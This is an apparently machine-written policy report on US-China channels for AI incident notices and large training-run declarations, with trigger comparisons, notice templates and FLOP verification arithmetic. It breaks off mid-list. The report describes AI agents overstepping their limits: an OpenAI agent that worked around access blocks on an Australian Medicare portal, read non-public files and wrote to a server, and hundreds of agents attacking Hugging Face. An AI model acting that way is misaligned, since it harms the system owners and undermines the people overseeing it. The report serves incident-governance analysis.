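# Data Sharing Between Rival Governments on AI Incidents and Training Runs: What Makes the Exchange Reliable

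## What would be exchanged, and what has been agreed so far

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) may still want to share some information about it, especially about serious accidents involving AI systems and about the largest training runs, the computations companies use to build new systems. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the main candidates for such an exchange. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology. Neither has agreed to report its training runs to the other, though this has been proposed. How useful any such exchange would be depends on whether each government can rely on what the other sends.

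### Incidents and training runs

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. "Compromise" means theft or tampering, such as an intruder copying a model or altering its instructions.

An AI incident can cross a border without anyone intending it. In June 2026, an agent (an AI system that takes actions on computers on its own) from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the portal had belonged to the Chinese state, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was a malfunction or an American operation. A Chinese scholar, in views summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that a government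 could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and recommends narrow steps where both sides share a risk, including communication mechanisms for AI incidents.

A foreign government also has a more ordinary reason to want news of an incident. If criminals have found a way to attack hospitals in one country with a widely used model, hospitals elsewhere may be next, and an early description of the method gives them time to prepare.

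A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. The developer's computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A run is "large" if its size is above an agreed amount, called the compute threshold.

A government wants to know about a rival's very large training runs because they are an early sign that a stronger model is coming, perhaps one useful for espionage or cyberattacks. This differs from its interest in incidents, since nothing has gone wrong when a run starts. A government that hears nothing about its rival's runs has to guess, and it may overestimate them and push its own developers to move faster.

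### Notices, declarations, hotlines and verification

A government sends an incident notice to tell another government that an AI incident has happened or is under way. Notices are urgent and unplanned, and the sender may have to write one before anyone understands the cause. A government makes a training-run declaration to tell another government that a large training run is planned, under way or finished. Developers prepare these runs in advance, so governments can declare them on a schedule. Notices and declarations are both self-reports, meaning data that a state supplies about its own activities.

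A hotline carries messages between two governments, but they can keep it working and never use it to admit an accident. Each government has to name a point of contact, the office that sends, receives and answers messages.

Verification means checking another party's self-reports through agreed procedures, such as site visits, and it requires the cooperation of the state being inspected. Independent observation means gathering evidence about a state's activities without its help, for example from satellite images of a data centre. Diplomats call notices and visits of this sort confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps meant to make states less likely to misread each other.

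### Four tests of a reliable exchange

As a working definition, an exchange is reliable if its data are accurate, complete, on time and still sent when relations are bad. Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted this definition. To see how an exchange can fail the first three tests, suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the computers of a port in the other country, and the first government sends a notice.

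- The notice is inaccurate if it blames a criminal gang when the sender knows that the company's own test went wrong. Investigators at the port then look for the wrong culprit.
- It is incomplete if it gives a true account of the break-in but omits that the agent also copied passwords for the power grid. The receiving government has read nothing false and is still exposed.
- It is late if it arrives on the fifth day, full and honest, after the receiving government has concluded that it was under attack and has struck back.

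One real failure of continuity involved military talks between China and the United States. In 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Despite high tension between the two countries, they resumed only in April 2024, some twenty months later.

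The tests can conflict, because a government that must report within hours will not have a complete account by then. An exchange can ease this by allowing a short first message and later corrections, provided that neither side treats a correction as proof of an earlier lie.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The diplomacy began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that he was confirming earlier remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May focused mainly on economic ties, according to Arms Control Today's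 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

The idea of reporting incidents became public on 20 September, after Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spent the day in New York with China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng preparing Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" and called for "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that he said the mechanism would be for national security incidents, and that Greer said US export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI talks. China's account, a far shorter Xinhua item that ran as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained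 little on AI beyond its headline and did not mention a mechanism.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He said they would discuss protocols for the incident line and try to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

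The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement when Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit. Close to midnight, the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduced the sentences on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and here it does not have its older technical meaning of a machine far more capable than people.

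Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but it confirmed the agreement on 26 September. The State Council, China's cabinet, published wording that matches the American text almost phrase for phrase, with "AI" instead of "SI" and the next exchange "in November" instead of "by November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points. The close match suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording together, and both sides agree that the channel exists.

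The agreed term, "communication channel", is weaker than the "notification mechanism" the United States proposed five days earlier, because it does not imply that either government will notify the other. The channel could carry notices, questions or denials, or go unused. Neither government has explained the change, which may only reflect a drafter's preference for a neutral term.

The two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has explained how a warning about an AI incident with military consequences would pass between the AI safety channel and the military one.

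### Shenzhen and after

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also revived the idea of notification. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) paraphrases him as describing the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

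Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control, the state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported. According to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. There was no public sign of the protocols that Bessent had placed on the Shenzhen agenda in September.

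In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed at their meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The leaders did issue a joint declaration with Russia in Shenzhen that included a passage on reducing nuclear risks. Also on 20 November, Trump told a press conference that the United States and China could set safeguards for "super intelligence" together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

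A further round of the dialogue may have followed on 27 November. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the two governments had confirmed that date, with He and Bessent as lead officials. This is a single report, and no public account has yet confirmed that the meeting took place.

### Where the two accounts diverge

American officials have talked mostly about threats and alerts, while Chinese officials have emphasised human control and steadier relations. This difference predates the 2026 agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in an earlier round of AI talks, China seemed to treat the dialogue as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like past climate talks, while the United States treated it as a specialised risk-management issue.

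A side that values a channel chiefly as a token of good relations has a reason to withdraw when relations sour, which bears on the test of continuity. Both sides could face that pressure in the 2026 talks, because the talks run through the officials who negotiate trade. UDN described preparations for the November round as part of the process for economic consultations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

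The dispute over what to call the technology matters less, but it shows how each side reports the other's consent. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. An incident channel is compatible with that view, since a government can report accidents without slowing its developers. A duty to declare training runs would be harder to reconcile with it.

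### What neither government has published

The September texts commit the two governments to building a communication line, but not to sending anything over it, answering messages, or keeping it open during a dispute.

The two governments have also published no triggers for using the channel or tiers of severity, though outside experts have proposed both. The morning after the announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give. Official descriptions have since varied. Bessent spoke of national security incidents in September and serious incidents in November, while the agreed text refers only to "incidents". If an AI system leaked the medical records of a million people, that would be an incident on any reading, but it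 might not be a matter of national security.

Neither government has publicly named an office responsible for its end of the line. Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He, a vice-premier, lead the dialogue, but officials at their level would not staff the line overnight. The text also sets no deadline, so a notice sent after a month would comply as fully as one sent after an hour.

Many AI incidents begin inside private firms, and a government can share only what it has learned. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said, in connection with the channel, what developers would have to report to their own authorities or how quickly.

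The AI wording of the two September texts does not cover training runs, and neither do the published Chinese statements on AI from May and November. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices comes closest, but it concerns methods, and a government could fully describe how it tests models without disclosing that a particular one is in training.

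## Incident notices: what triggers them and what they say

The September agreement set up a channel for incidents but did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. The two governments need to settle this before the first emergency, because an official who is unsure whether an event counts has good reason to delay alerting a rival.

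### The two proposals from IAPS

The most detailed recommendations for this channel's notices are provisional ones that Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made soon after the Beijing summit in May. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour creates a danger to human life or property that requires "an urgent large-scale response". The need for such a response sets a high bar. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose to one patient endangers a life, but it would not trigger a notice abroad because a hospital can deal with the danger.

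Elmgren and Koh would use the channel to share technical facts about risks that both countries face, including accidents, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. They leave out slow-onset problems, such as a model whose performance declines gradually, because these need sustained repair rather than an emergency response. They also leave out clearly hostile incidents that investigators have attributed to a state, which they would send through other mechanisms.

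Excluding state attacks requires knowing who carried them out, which takes time. A company that discovers its model has been stolen may not know for weeks whether the thief worked for a gang or a government. Read literally, the rule allows governments to use the channel during those weeks, because nobody has yet attributed the theft to a state. But Elmgren and Koh also rule out using the channel for attribution, so the victim's government could report the theft over it but would have to ask elsewhere whether the other side was responsible.

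Notices would be voluntary, and the channel would impose no enforceable commitments. The two researchers prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds to them like regulation. They expect a modest arrangement to be easier to agree on, particularly if both governments see similar risks, and they point out that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The drawback is that a government that received no notices for a month would have little way to tell whether nothing had happened or the other government had chosen not to send one.

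The recommendations also announce a three-tier framework for when the governments would use the channel and how it would work in each case, but they do not define the tiers. The framework builds on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, information sharing is a continuous exchange for learning, and incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. Applied to two governments, this distinction suggests one tier for routinely sharing lessons, a second for incident notices and a third for contact while both sides are dealing with an emergency. This is an inference, and IAPS may divide the tiers differently in its full report.

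In a later proposal, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended a standing body with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic governance;
3. establishing procedures for incident notices;
4. consulting and reviewing after an incident.

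Under this plan the two governments would write the definition of an incident together. They could raise near misses and slow problems in the routine exchange, and a sender could correct a hurried first message during the review. Godek and Elmgren modelled the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The suspension of talks under that agreement in 2022 shows that regular meetings are not enough to protect a dialogue from a political crisis.

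Other specialists doubt that the governments can agree on fixed triggers so early. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour regular meetings of technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings if something "extraordinary or urgent" happens. They think the red lines listed by the industry analyst Paul Triolo, which included model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations, are too ambitious for the next phase. Their proposal would be easier to negotiate, but each government would decide for itself what counts as extraordinary, so neither could show that the other had failed to send a required notice.

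### Where each trigger draws the line

Three hypothetical cases show how much the choice of trigger matters. In the first, a near miss, a company's AI agent gets into a hospital network abroad during a test, and an engineer stops it before it changes anything. In the second, a theft, criminals copy a company's most capable model but have not yet used it. In the third, a slow decline, an AI system that reads medical scans in both countries makes slightly more errors each month.

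Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. An unsigned outline, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes that a government report any incident in which an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour.

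Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a more elaborate scheme for general international use. Assessors check an incident against eight criteria, then label it "escalate" if it requires international coordination, "alert" if other countries should hear of it, or "discard". Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate" even if nobody has yet been harmed: a developer's loss of control over its system, the theft of a model's weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model), and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

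The table applies the wording of each trigger to the three cases.

| Trigger | Near miss | Stolen model | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that requires an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably no notice | Notice, unless the thief is known to be a state | No notice |
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No notice | No notice until someone does harm with it | Possibly, once the harm is serious |
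| More than one person harmed, $200,000 lost, or an hour's disruption | Notice if the breach counts as serious | Probably no notice | Notice once the losses add up |
| Eight criteria (Gomez and colleagues) | Alert | Escalate | Depends on how assessors group the errors |

Existing definitions also differ on near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts harm that almost happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, separates incidents from "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. A hazard can be far from an emergency. The OECD's monitor of AI news applied the label to press reports that the US and Chinese governments were considering talks, in an entry titled *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and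 Economic Crises* (2026). A duty to notify every hazard would therefore be unworkable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as a design choice separate from the type of incident.

The argument for an early notice is stronger for the stolen model. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs under three conditions: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. Theft can meet all three. The developer knows the model is gone but not what the thieves are doing with it, while a foreign bank under attack sees the damage but doesn't know where the tool came from. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that members must report even a single case of smallpox. By their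 reading, California's law on frontier AI counts a theft of weights only once it has led to death, injury or property damage.

Gradual decline doesn't fit any of the triggers well, because there is no clear moment from which to count a reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues call lasting harms of this kind "standing conditions". Requiring a notice whenever such harm is present would produce constant alerts, but exempting it would leave the problem unreported. They recommend reporting abnormal changes instead, such as an error rate that rises above an agreed tolerance, but this requires common categories and years of comparable data. Regular meetings suit these matters better than an emergency line. Beijing may well want to discuss them, since Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Chinese university, suggested "systemic risks" as one of three headings for the dialogue, alongside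 malfunctions and misuse by non-state actors.

Incidents involving nuclear command are a special case. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both leaders. A scheme borrowed from civilian law could easily omit this rule. The second of the eight criteria respects existing exemptions for military systems, and Gomez and colleagues discarded their one military case under it. An AI fault in a missile-warning system could be excluded in the same way. There is some hope of agreement on nuclear risk. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, polled veterans of official US-China dialogues on twelve possible topics for AI safety talks, nuclear risk was one of only two that they gave a better than even chance of progress.

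### What a notice would contain

A first message needs little information, as accident reporting in other fields shows. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Standard 01.4 Investigation*, which covers accidents in Britain's armed forces, the person reporting passes on as much as possible. The minimum includes the type of equipment and activity, a description, the place and time, any known casualties and a contact. It does not include the cause, and an officer can provide the required details within minutes.

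An AI incident notice could work with six entries. The first is time: when the event began, when the sender discovered it and whether it is still going on. The second is the type of system, for example "a general-purpose model acting as an agent", so the receiver knows what behaviour to look for. Under the unsigned outline, the sender would also supply a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. This would be awkward for a model that a company has kept secret, though harmless for a product already on sale.

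The next entry, on effects, lists which systems or people the incident has reached, especially in the receiving country. The containment entry states whether the sender has stopped the system and what the receiver should do to protect itself. The last entry names a contact who can answer technical questions immediately.

The remaining entry, confidence, should be rated separately for each claim, because a sender may be certain that its own company's agent was involved but unsure what the agent copied. Gomez and colleagues tested their scheme on ten incidents and discarded one, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Two wary governments would be safer sending such a case marked "AI involvement unconfirmed" than waiting for proof.

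The sender should also be able to state that it did not intend the event. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours, but it is the first thing a rival government will want to know. A denial does not prove that the event was unintended, but it commits the sender to a claim the receiver can test.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the wording of these entries draw on the OECD's common reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and a harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the OECD framework as an intended global benchmark. Here it would mainly provide a common vocabulary, so that "serious" means the same in an American notice and a Chinese one. But China is not an OECD member and may prefer a jointly written list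 with much the same content.

A definition is also only part of a reporting rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident and breaks a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. The OECD's definition provides the trigger. The governments would have to negotiate an addressee and a timeframe, and a voluntary channel would have no consequence for failing to report.

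### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. This incident is a real case on which to test the form. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was researching public spending on health, met blocks and found a way around them. The agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI described the episode as an unintended result of an internal evaluation.

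Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on official documents. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had logged it by 12 August and emailed the Australian authorities at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. The email came 83 days after the access, or 84 counting from the US date.

The form would have been blank on 19 June. OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August, and the government's own systems had missed it. The table reconstructs the notice at three later dates, assuming that OpenAI knew in August whose agent was involved and that by 10 September its review had reached the findings it later published.

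| Entry | 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 June; discovered in August | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| System type | OpenAI agent under internal evaluation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Effects | Unauthorised access to a government statistics portal; extent unknown | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names; no evidence of access to patient records | The agent also wrote files to a server; three other sites possibly affected |
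| Containment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed by Australia | No evidence of a wider compromise |
| Confidence | High on whose agent it was, low on effects | Moderate on effects, from the company's review alone | Higher on patient data, where both sides agree; forensic work continues |
| Contact | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the investigation |

The August version has gaps, but Australia would have known from it which portal to examine and which day's records to pull, so the missing details were a poor reason to wait. Of the 83 days, about 54 passed before the company had logged the access, and at least 29 more before it wrote. A rule on notices could have shortened only the second period. The unsigned outline would also fail here, because it asks for a report within 48 hours of the incident. That deadline would have expired on 21 June, when nobody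 knew there was anything to report, so the deadline has to run from discovery.

The delay continued after the email was sent. Australian officials saw it on 11 September, and the agency that runs Medicare's systems reported the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September.

Most of the proposed triggers would have produced no notice of this breach. The portal held aggregate figures, nobody was hurt and no service stopped, so the breach did not meet Chan's threshold of serious harm or the IAPS definition, which requires an urgent, large-scale response. Only Triolo's access trigger clearly covers it. The result under the eight criteria is uncertain. An agent that works around blocks might count as a loss of developer control, which means immediate escalation, but Gomez and colleagues gave only an "alert" to a coding agent that had publicly targeted a software maintainer on its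 own initiative. Australia still considered the breach serious and set up a task force.

Australia could also complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the portal had been Chinese and its operators had found the traces first, a later notice would have looked like an excuse, even if it was entirely true.

### Low and high thresholds

A low threshold would have triggered a notice in the Medicare case, but it would also trigger many others. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas. Under the outline's figures, a car crash that injured two people could require a notice to a foreign government if an AI system was driving. Officials who receive many notices will read them less carefully, and a false alarm at a tense moment could cause the kind of misunderstanding the channel exists to prevent.

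At the other extreme, California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The money figure is 5,000 times the outline's. If an incident of that size crossed the border, the other government would know about it long before a notice arrived, so the sender could only explain the disaster rather than warn of it. A channel with so high a threshold might also sit unused for years, leaving staff without practice when they needed to use it. Elmgren and Koh would counter this with regular non-emergency exchanges.

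Grouping related events can reduce the number of notices without raising the threshold. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and under an access trigger one notice should cover all of them. European rules already require banks to combine incidents that share a root cause, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Grouping also reveals patterns. The Medicare access seems minor by itself, but together with the Hugging Face attack and the incidents at the three other Australian sites, it suggests a fault in how the company's agents respond to barriers, which another government would want to know about.

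The best triggers for urgent notices are facts that a sender can establish quickly, without first measuring the damage. Three qualify on the evidence here: a company's agent has entered government or critical systems in the other country, someone has stolen a highly capable model, or an AI fault has affected nuclear command. Each should prompt a short notice as soon as the sender discovers it, however small the harm so far. The threshold can be much higher for incidents that stay inside one country. Near misses at home or a slow decline in performance can wait for the next regular meeting.

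## Declaring large training runs

When a government notifies a rival of an incident, it warns of a danger that may reach the rival too, but when it declares a training run, it reveals how strong it expects to become. If Washington told Beijing that an American company was about to spend two months training its largest model yet, Chinese officials would learn what their competitor could afford and roughly when the model would be ready.

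Governments rarely volunteer information of this kind. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for AI companies, officials and academics. It notes that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities. The measures participants chose include crisis hotlines and incident sharing, but not declarations of training runs. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation*, China has similarly resisted a formal agreement to tell the United States about missile launches in advance, citing operational security and intelligence gathering.

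Declarations have one practical advantage over incident notices because governments can send them on a schedule. If each side also reports when it has nothing to declare, the receiver would notice a missing declaration at once.

### Who has proposed declarations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely. Their proposal has a sequence of stages, two of which include declarations.

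Scher and colleagues outline a hypothetical path for the United States and China, which they do not present as a recommendation. At an early, voluntary stage, the two countries would notify each other before major training runs and major deployments (releases of a model for use). Once a year they would also exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms.

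At the later stage, a treaty would require each member to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to a joint technical body before the run started. The report would include an estimate of the total FLOP, and the body's staff would get supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a declaration would be a request for permission rather than only a notice, as it is at the voluntary stage. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether. A companion draft, Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same two thresholds.

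*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts from national law. Companies would first notify their own governments of planned runs. Regulators might later demand a risk assessment and eventually approve each run in advance, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would align the national systems and monitor them. The two rivals would then rely on the agency's view of each other's rules and have less need to message each other directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers agreements under which a run violates the terms if it exceeds a FLOP limit or has no licence.

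Even advocates of slowing AI down did not ask for declarations in 2026. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five goals for the two governments. These included an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions, but no exchange of data on training runs. On 8 September, Bessent dismissed a pause in development, arguing that China would not pause.

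A voluntary declaration has a better chance of adoption than the treaty because it does not require anyone to pause. Shoker and colleagues note that voluntary measures are easier to negotiate and can start small and grow into formal rules. They are also easier to discard, which is a weakness in an exchange that has to continue when relations are bad. The treaty's limits are much further from current practice. Its ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

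### Two ways to compute the size of a run

A government can estimate the size of a run from the model or from the hardware. The calculation from the model uses two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: about 2 to make a prediction and about 4 to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

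6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The calculation from the hardware multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a top speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 100,000 such chips at 40% of top speed, the developer gets

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

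Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁶ by this rate gives 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

If a declaration includes the dates and the number of chips, the receiver can estimate the compute used and compare it with the declared total. Suppose the sender declares 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 70-day run, but the chips would have delivered 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at 40% of top speed. The chips may have run at only 20%, half of them may have been doing other work, or the run may have been larger than declared. The gap does not prove that the sender lied, but the receiver can ask which explanation is correct.

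The reported run time can also be too short. If the developer finished the same run in 14 days, the declared chips would have had to work at 99% of their top speed throughout. This is implausible, so the developer probably used more chips than the sender declared, or used faster, less precise arithmetic.

Only the developer knows for certain how many parameters and tokens a run used. A rival has a better chance of estimating the hardware from outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate measure of a site's electricity use would give a rough estimate of its FLOP.

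The comparison works only if both governments count in the same way. Three choices can change the result:

- **Arithmetic.** Chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.
- **Active parameters.** Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth, its run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a government that counted every parameter would overstate it tenfold.
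- **Repeated work.** If a fault forces a developer to repeat a week of training, the hardware total includes that week and the calculation from the model does not.

### Before, during and after a run

A declaration before a run gives the other government time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses companies reporting to governments. He notes that states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's public announcement, and warns that this could lead them to overreact. Even a declaration just before the 35-day run would give the other government five weeks to strengthen its cyber defences before the model was finished.

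Declarations during a run correct the plan declared beforehand. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in 2026 after their models broke into outside systems, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Without an update, a rival government that had been given an end date might have concluded that the original date was false. In a voluntary exchange, the sender could report when a run starts, stops for more than a few days or outgrows its declared size. Scher and colleagues' treaty would go much further by letting its technical body obtain checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. A model's escape from its test environment during training is an AI incident, and the government should send a notice without waiting for the next update.

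After a run, the sender can replace estimates with final figures, which also help to show that no forbidden run took place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer show this partly by proving which other runs it carried out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the remaining chip time was too little for a violation.

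This requires a nearly complete register. The 100,000 chips in the example spend 35 days of the year on the declared run and could complete nine more runs of the same size in the remaining 330 days. Declaring the one large run therefore gives almost no evidence about hidden runs unless the sender also accounts for how the chips were used during the rest of the year.

Final figures can also improve the threshold. Under the treaty draft, the technical body could test finished models to learn what abilities a given amount of training now produces, then recommend raising or lowering the limits. A voluntary exchange would have no such body, but each government could compare a run's declared size with the model's performance once the developer released it.

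### What a declaration would contain

Belfield lists eight items that a company could share before a run:

1. the expected start and end dates;
2. the expected FLOP;
3. a description of the training data;
4. the expected abilities and risks of the model;
5. the plan for monitoring it during training;
6. the location, ownership, energy source and capacity of the computing site;
7. the security measures;
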